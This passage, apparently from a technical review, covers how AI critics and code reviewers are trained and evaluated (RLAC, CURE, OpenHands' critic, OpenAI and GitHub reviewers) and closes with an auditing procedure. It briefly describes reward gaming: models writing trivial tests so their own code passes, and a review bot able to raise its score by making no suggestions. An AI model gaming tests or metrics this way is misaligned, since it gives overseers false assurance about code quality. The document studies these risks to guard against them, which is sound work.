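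One possible explanation is that Cao and He compared the scores with a graded result, such as the share of tests passed, in which case the formula doesn't apply. Another is that they may have averaged Spearman over groups for the same task but pooled all tasks for AUC. But an average Spearman correlation of 0.71 within groups of eight would still require a within-group AUC of about 0.91, so the critic would be much better within tasks than across them. The studies of pooled and within-task AUC found the opposite.

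The AUC column may instead belong to another experiment. Its values, 60.4, 67.5 and 72.8, also appear in the paper's results for a different task, deciding which generated tests to trust. Three critics are unlikely to get identical figures on both tasks by chance.

The difference affects how plausible Cao and He's explanation of the method is. They report that the advantages become less noisy only once ρ exceeds about 0.4. With an AUC of 0.728 within groups where two of eight programs pass, ρ would average about 0.34. If the AUC is really above 0.91, their explanation is more plausible and the critic is far better than the table suggests. The gains in pass rate could be real in either case, but the reliability table doesn't yet explain them.

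### A critic that has to name a failing input

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) bases rewards on the result of running the program instead of on the critic's score. The critic reads a program and proposes one input that should make it fail. A validator runs the program on that input and compares the output with a reference solution's. If the outputs differ, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If they match, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

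For `open_safe`, a critic that proposed `/safedir_old/notes.txt` would win, because the program opens the file and a correct reference rejects it. If the critic proposed `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, it would lose, because both would reject the path. A false alarm therefore doesn't lower the generator's reward, as long as the reference is correct. The generator can still get a full reward for a wrong program if the critic picks an input that the program handles correctly.

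Wu and colleagues used DPO to train the generator to produce programs that passed the critic's test rather than ones that failed it, and to train the critic to produce inputs that exposed a failure. They started from two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over several benchmarks.

| Training reward | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 55.1% |
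| Fixed reward model | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| The dataset's own tests | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| RLAC | 53.2% | 56.6% |

RLAC's gains over ordinary tests are small, at 0.9 and 0.7 points, but it trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. Training with the fixed reward model made the base model worse.

RLAC depends on its reference solutions. The dataset had none, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write them and kept those that did well on the original tests. The appendix to an earlier version, *RLAC* (2025), puts their accuracy at 99.7%. That figure may overstate how reliable they are in training, because the critic looks for inputs that the original tests don't cover, where nobody has checked the references. Suppose the reference for `open_safe` uses `commonpath` but doesn't follow symbolic links. A better program that does follow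 them would refuse a link leading out of `/safedir`, while the reference would open it. The critic would then be rewarded for a failure that is really the reference's mistake. Such errors persist, so the critic could learn to look for them.

In a separate experiment on short biographies, Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones. Training with the adversarial critic then provided no benefit, and the share of correct facts fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7%.

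### Training a generator and a test writer together

The method CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) have the model write 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem. They run every program on all 16 tests and on the dataset's own tests. A program's reward is the number of the dataset's tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

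If all the correct programs pass a new test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails it, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. The table shows three tests for `open_safe`, in a group with two correct programs and six wrong ones. Four of the wrong programs open the file in `/safedir_old`.

| Generated test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
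|---|---|---|---|
| `/safedir_old/notes.txt` must be refused | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | +4 |
| `/etc/passwd` must be refused | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| `/safedir_old/notes.txt` must open | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 | −4 |

A simpler reward would give 1 to any test that all the correct programs pass. The first two tests would then get the same reward, so the model could end up writing easy tests. With the simpler reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

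Training improved the tests far more than the programs. For models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The pass rate rose by 5.3 points for a single program and by 9.0 points when the generated tests were used to choose the best of several programs. In another experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote the tests used to reward a 14-billion-parameter generator, which improved about as much as it did with the dataset's tests.

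Wang, Yang and colleagues proved that choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes almost perfectly reliable as the number of tests grows, if the tests favor correct programs on average. The proof assumes errors are independent. But the same model writes the programs and the tests, so if it misreads a task, both may contain the same mistake. More tests would then add support for the wrong programs.

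CURE doesn't need reference solutions, but its dependence on existing tests limits what the test writer can learn. If a program passes all of those tests but follows a symbolic link out of `/safedir`, CURE still counts it as correct. A new test that exposes the fault would then fail a program counted as correct, so the test's reward can't be positive and may be negative. Training therefore discourages the model from finding faults that the existing tests miss, even though new tests would be most useful there.

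### One model or two

CURE's test writer gets only the problem description, not the program, so it is hard for it to target a particular bug. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, give the example of finding how far lanterns must shine to light a whole street. One program checks the gaps between the lanterns and the right end of the street, but forgets the left end. A tester with access to the code can target this omission by putting all the lanterns on the right. With lanterns at 8 and 9 on a street of length 10, the program returns a distance of 1 instead of 8.

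Tang and colleagues trained one model to write such tests and to repair programs that fail them. It solved 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with 23.1% for CURE, which they retrained on the same data with the same base model. When the test writer could not see the program, the system solved 30.0%. Reading the code therefore accounts for less than half of the advantage over CURE, and the ability to repair programs probably explains much of the rest. About a quarter of the checked tests had the wrong expected output. Requiring repairs to pass the generated tests, instead of treating the tests as hints, lowered the share of problems solved to 31.1%.

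Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code-A1* that a model that tests its own code can collect easy rewards by writing trivial tests that its program is sure to pass. This is a reason to hide the program from the model. They instead use two separate models and reward the tester for making the generator's programs fail. A reference solution supplies the expected outputs, so the tester can't earn rewards with incorrect tests. Tang and colleagues keep a single model but train its two roles in separate stages, with a similar reward for exposing bugs. Opposed rewards and a reliable check on the tests may therefore matter more than having two models.

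Training one set of weights on very different kinds of output can cause another problem. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on MBPP. In a second run, they also trained the same adapter to choose the better of two programs and to repair failing ones. The table compares the runs after five rounds.

| | GRPO alone | GRPO plus comparison and repair |
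|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on training problems | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Pass rate on HumanEval, not used in training | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Distance from the original model (KL divergence) | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of training programs | about 180 tokens | 95 tokens |

The difference on HumanEval is about four problems, with one random seed, so it could be chance. The other changes are much larger. The model moved 34 times as far from its original behavior, and its programs became about half as long. A sixth round raised the second run's training pass rate to 69.6%, but its HumanEval score stayed below the 79.6% it had before training.

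ExecuCritic already uses separate adapters for the two jobs, as Batjargal and Tomuro recommend, so their result is not strong evidence against it, especially since most of their extra training was on repair and none was on predicting pass or fail. Cao and He found that giving up the shared base model lowered the average by 1.4 points, so sharing the frozen weights while separating the adapters may be a good compromise, though they did not report a version with a single shared adapter.

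### Joint or staged training

Two of these studies directly compare a frozen critic with one that keeps training on code. In Cao and He's experiment, training the critic first and then the generator lowered the average from 48.3% to 46.2%. But the system also uses its critic after training to choose between finished programs, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from worse rewards and how much from worse choices.

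Wu and colleagues measured how often the critic's proposed input exposed a real error. With a frozen critic, the rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, and the proposed inputs became minor variations of earlier ones. With an updated critic, the rate stayed above 39%. Some decline is natural, because a better generator leaves fewer errors to find. But the updated critic found errors more often even though its generator improved more. Updating the critic had only a small effect on the generator, which reached 93.3% on HumanEval with the updated critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

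A frozen critic can still be useful. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a generator that trained by revising its answers with feedback from a frozen verifier. Its success rate on first attempts rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving it. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so an outdated verifier could give unhelpful advice but couldn't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. An outdated critic is probably more dangerous when its own score is part of the reward, as in ExecuCritic.

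The critic may also need to adapt as the generator's ability to use advice changes. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between training the critic and the generator on writing tasks without an automatic check. The critic earns a reward only if it identifies a real weakness, the generator follows the advice, and the revision improves that aspect of the answer. For code, a critique that misdescribes a program but happens to lead to a passing revision would not be rewarded under this stricter rule.

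Updating the critic and generator in turns might provide much of the benefit of joint training with less risk. Tang and colleagues trained their model to repair programs, then to find the remaining bugs, and then to repair those. The system solved 34.7% of problems with all three stages and 26.3% with only the first. A team could similarly retrain a critic every few hundred steps and check each new version on held-out programs before it affects the generator. Neither Cao and He nor Wu and colleagues compared periodic retraining with continuous updates, so it isn't known how often a critic needs retraining.

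## Using a critic where there are no hidden tests

When a developer asks an agent for a new feature, usually nobody has written tests for it yet. The project's existing tests can show that old features still work, but not that the new one does. Teams that use a critic at this point mostly do so in one of four ways.

| Use | What the critic does | What it has to be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | scores several attempts so that the team runs or reads only the best | ordering attempts at the same task |
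| Early stopping | accepts the first attempt that scores above a threshold | giving scores that mean the same on every task |
| Revision | sends a critique back to the generator | giving advice that repairs more than it breaks |
| Review | comments on a proposed change for a person | being right often enough that people keep reading |

ExecuCritic's loop combines ranking and revision, but the executor decides when it stops.

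### Learning from code that survives

In March 2026, OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, released a critic for ranking and early stopping. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 38,241 real conversations with the agent into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent says it has finished. Instead of test results, they used two outcomes as labels: whether the project merged the pull request, and code survival, the share of the lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged change.

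Only 6% of the segments had a merge label and 4% a survival label. To learn from the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model mark every segment for 24 features, such as too little testing or a user's request to undo the work. A 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict both the features and the outcome. The table shows how well different versions of the critic ranked segments they had not trained on.

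| Training data | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Production, merge labels only | 0.64 | – |
| Production, merge labels and features | 0.58 | – |
| Production, survival labels only | – | 0.65 |
| Production, survival labels and features | – | 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing. It had much less data than the best critic, but that isn't the main reason, because the version trained on survival labels alone reached 0.65 with only 4,266 labeled production segments added to its 4,238 benchmark runs.

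In *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), OpenHands calls survival a stronger training signal than merging because the critic trained on survival scored 0.69 and the one trained on merging scored 0.58. But each critic was tested on the outcome it was trained to predict, so survival may just be easier to predict. Nearly every segment is also a different request, so part of the 0.69 may come from recognizing which requests are hard.

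### What merging and survival leave out

Suppose an agent writes the six lines of `open_safe`, and the developer notices the fault and replaces the line that uses `startswith` before merging. Five of the six lines remain, so survival is 0.83. The best critic in the table was trained to count a segment as a success only if every line survived, so it would learn to treat this function as a failure. Another version, which required only half the lines to survive, would learn to treat it as a success. If the developer misses the fault, all six lines survive and both critics learn to approve the function.

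Survival is also measured when the code is merged, so a bug that users report a month later doesn't lower it. And correct lines may disappear because the developer prefers a different approach or changes the request.

Merging is a cruder measure. Every segment behind a pull request gets the same label, even one whose code a later segment completely rewrote. A project may also leave a good change unmerged because nobody wants the feature. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those with only AI review, compared with 68.4% of those with only human review. The paper attributes the gap to noisy AI comments, but some changes may have received only AI review because people ignored the ones they didn't want.

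The 24 features suggest that these outcomes follow correctness only loosely. On SWE-bench, runs with too little testing passed 21 percentage points less often than other runs, but in production the difference was 1 point. Users may have done the missing testing themselves, or they may not have noticed the faults. Production runs in which the user asked to undo the work succeeded 13 points less often. A critic trained on survival probably learns a lot about whether users will keep the code, which matters to OpenHands, but less about whether the code is correct.

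### Choosing an attempt and stopping early

Wang and colleagues also tested the critic on SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests could check its choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts at every task. The critic's top choice out of the eight passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 45.6% for the benchmark-trained critic's top choice.

These figures cover only the 148 of 500 tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed. On the other 352, the choice of attempt makes no difference. A table in the paper's appendix appears to cover all 500 tasks, and in it the critic raises the pass rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

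Some of this gain may come from telling the two generators apart. When choosing among four attempts, the critic beat a random choice by 14.8 points in the mixed pool, but by only 3.9 points with Sonnet alone and 2.6 points with Opus alone. If one model solved many more of these tasks than the other, a critic could gain a lot by preferring that model's style. A useful baseline would always pick an attempt by the stronger model without reading the code.

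For early stopping, the critic accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5, with a limit of eight. It used 1.35 attempts per task on average, 83% fewer than running all eight, and did 17.7 points better than a random choice. But the critic gained less, 15.9 points, when it could choose from all eight attempts, and the benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points from early stopping even though it ranked attempts worse than chance. Something other than good judgement probably contributes to these gains. A team could check this on its own tasks by comparing the critic with a baseline that randomly rejects attempts at the same rate.

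Teams can also use the critic to choose training data. A generator solved 47.8% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on segments that the critic rated highly, compared with 46.2% after fine-tuning on random segments and 50.4% after fine-tuning on segments whose code had survived completely. The critic's advantage over random selection is only eight tasks, so it may be due to chance. Selecting by actual survival scored highest, so a team that knows the real outcome should probably use that instead of the critic's prediction.

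### When most warnings are wrong

Writing review comments for people is harder than ranking attempts, because most of the changes the reviewer sees are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer flags 90% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 45 faulty changes and 95 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct.

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags. Precision depends heavily on how common faults are.

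| Faulty changes | Faulty changes flagged (recall) | Sound changes flagged | Flags that are right (precision) | Faulty among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 76% | 2.1% |

The first three rows describe the same reviewer. Its precision would be 90% on a benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and sound changes, but developers would find that two out of three of its warnings were false. The last row describes a stricter reviewer. Developers would probably find it much more useful, even though it has a lower Youden's J (0.59 instead of 0.80) and misses 20 of the 50 faults, compared with 5 for the first reviewer.

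### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI made this trade deliberately. Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall and want the reviewer to show a comment only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real fault would waste an hour if missed, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. The expected time saved by showing a comment, in minutes, is then 75 × P(correct) − 25, so a comment is worth showing if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The reviewer with 32% precision is just below that threshold. If the fault would waste ten hours, a chance of about 4% is enough, so a reviewer should comment on serious faults at lower confidence.

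Many earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. Access to the whole repository matters because a fault may depend on other files. For example, a reviewer that sees only `open_safe` can't tell whether the rest of the program ever creates symbolic links.

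The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The lower rate may mean more false alarms on Codex's code, or authors may be less inclined to work on code they didn't write themselves. Neither rate measures the reviewer's accuracy, since authors sometimes follow bad advice and ignore good advice. In a talk about the system, Trębacz describes dismissing comments on familiar code, then finding only after an hour's work that they were right.

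To measure recall, the researchers used problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. This probably overstates recall, because it leaves out problems that the earlier reviewer missed. The new reviewer found many of the confirmed problems with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had spent. However, its recall was lower on Codex-written code and fell faster there as its budget shrank. The same underlying model writes and reviews that code but, as in Zhang's tests, it isn't clear whether that is the cause. Either way, a team that uses quick reviews to save money should measure recall separately on model-written code.

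OpenAI trains its generator with a different checker from the reviewer it deploys. The training checker tolerates more false alarms and can use information that the deployed reviewer lacks. For example, it can be given the requirement that `open_safe` must refuse `/safedir_old`. The deployed reviewer has to infer whether the developer wanted that directory excluded, and it may raise a false alarm if it infers wrongly.

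### Newer figures and how companies count

The most recent large deployment is GitHub's code reviewer. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three versions of it. Lite uses four AI reviewers that vote on each problem. Balanced uses three, and another model checks their findings. Max uses eight. In tests of Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, Balanced had the highest precision, and 75% of its comments pointed to real problems. GitHub estimates that Lite catches 57% of problems, Balanced 61% and Max 67%, at median costs of $0.19, $1.18 and $7.90 per review.

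Combining models from different companies seems to help. On GitHub's benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs for $3 per review, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. But the answer key is based on judgment rather than on running the code. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026), GitHub collected possible problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, then judged them against a shared set of criteria. A bug that didn't turn up in any of those sources doesn't count as missed.

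Independent researchers have mostly counted developers' reactions. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates don't show that Copilot was more accurate, because the tools comment on different things. Almost 89% of Codex's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's resolved comments were about documentation or style.

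An unresolved comment is not always a bad one either. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved, and in another 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose. The main objection was that the comment was wrong in only 67 discussions.

Other measures depend even more on how people behave. Anthropic says engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but engineers may ignore a false alarm without marking it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that engineers overrode its reviewer on only 0.6% of 48,095 proposed changes. That reviewer leans towards approval and blocks a change only for serious problems, so engineers have no reason to override it for most false alarms.

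In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) define the precision of OpenHands' review bot as the share of its suggestions that developers adopt, and count a pull request with no suggestions as perfect. A bot could therefore raise its score by making no suggestions. OpenHands also offers a tool that has an agent fix whatever the reviewers flag and resubmit until every check passes. If an agent adopts suggestions automatically, the adoption rate no longer shows whether the suggestions were right.

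### A written critique or the raw failure

When a draft fails, the generator can receive a critique or the raw output of the failed tests. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the raw output helps. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. After each failure, the researchers restored the original code and let the model try again, either with both its failed patch and the test output or with neither. The table shows the share of failures that the second attempt fixed.

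| Generator | Fresh attempt | With patch and test output |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained with GRPO | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Trained to recover from failures | 17.0% | 19.0% |

Each of these gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that failure evidence helps a generator that hasn't learned to use it. Training on second attempts is not enough by itself, since a generator that practiced them without seeing the evidence fixed only 12.6% of its failures when it was given the evidence.

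Showing the generator its failed patch may be what hurts its next attempt. The generator trained to recover from failures fixed 15.7% of them when it saw only the patch and 20.4% when it saw only the test output. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the GRPO-trained generator submitted the same patch again and failed the same two tests. A critique that quotes a lot of the failed code might also lead the generator to repeat a bad idea.

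Liufu and colleagues didn't test written critiques, so we don't know whether a good critic would work better than the raw output. A fair comparison would give the same generator either a fresh attempt or a retry with the raw output, a critique, or both, with the same total number of attempts in each case. Their evidence also came from the benchmark's own hidden tests.

A team without hidden tests can still find evidence of failures by running the software. Wang and Smith describe an agent that installs the changed program, uses it as a customer would and reports the commands and their output. For `open_safe`, the agent might report that the function opened `/safedir_old/notes.txt`. If the requirement is clear, that output is more reliable than a critic's opinion, and the generator can use it directly.

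### Trusting a clean review too much

People may read a change less carefully after an AI reviewer has approved it. The stricter reviewer in the base-rate table catches 30 of 50 faults. If human reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they check, 25 faults get through without the AI reviewer. With it, 10 get through if people check the unflagged changes as carefully as before. If they stop checking those changes, 20 get through, and most of the benefit is lost.

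In the same talk, Trębacz says OpenAI has seen people treat the reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe. The company tracks how many problems slip through, and so far the effect seems small. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a survey by TestMu AI, which sells testing tools. Among teams that use one model to judge another's code, 29% shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. This is only a correlation. As in Newman and colleagues' survey, overloaded teams may be the ones that turn to AI.

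Many companies have little independent checking. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers; CodeRabbit sells an AI reviewer. Of those surveyed, 47% worked at organizations that rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. According to Inc. Russia, only 22% said their companies track defects found after release, and 24% said they track no review measures. Counting reviews would not reveal the lack of independent checking, because AI agents do most reviews of AI-written changes, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026).

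Over-reliance can also make an AI reviewer look better than it is. GitHub estimates recall in production from how much human review is still needed. If people trust a clean review and stop commenting, the estimate rises even though the AI reviewer catches no more bugs.

### Checking verdicts after deployment

A team can avoid this by running a random sample of changes itself, including changes that the reviewer approved.

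1. Save every verdict, score and comment before anyone acts on it, along with the version of the code and of the reviewer. Record whether a person or a model wrote the change.

2. Each month, draw separate random samples of flagged and unflagged changes. Give them to people who don't know the verdicts.

3. For each flagged change, run the input that the comment names, or write one that would show the fault. For each unflagged change, write new tests from the original request and run them. A different model can propose the tests, but a person should confirm the expected results. Where a comment concerns design, ask a maintainer.

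4. Scale the results up to all the changes. Suppose the team checks 70 of 140 flagged changes and finds that 22 are faulty, then checks 86 of 860 unflagged changes and finds one fault. The estimates are 44 faults caught and 10 missed, for a recall of 81%. But one fault in 86 is compatible with a fault rate of up to 6%, which would mean about 54 missed faults and a recall of only 45%. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of unflagged changes are faulty, the team has to check about 300 and find no faults.

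5. Put some known faults through the reviewer as well, such as old bugs from the same project restored on a private copy. This measures recall with far fewer changes, although known bugs may be easier to find than new ones. When users report a bug, trace it to the change that caused it and look up the verdict.

6. Repeat the check whenever the generator or the reviewer changes, and report human-written and model-written code separately. Include plenty of nearly correct changes, since these caused the largest drop in *Aletheia*. Wang and colleagues also recommend watching for shifts in the critic's scores. A shift may be harmless, but it's a good reason to run the next check early.

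7. Decide in advance what happens if the results are bad. For example, if more than 2% of unflagged changes turn out to be faulty, a person has to read every change to security-related files until the rate falls.
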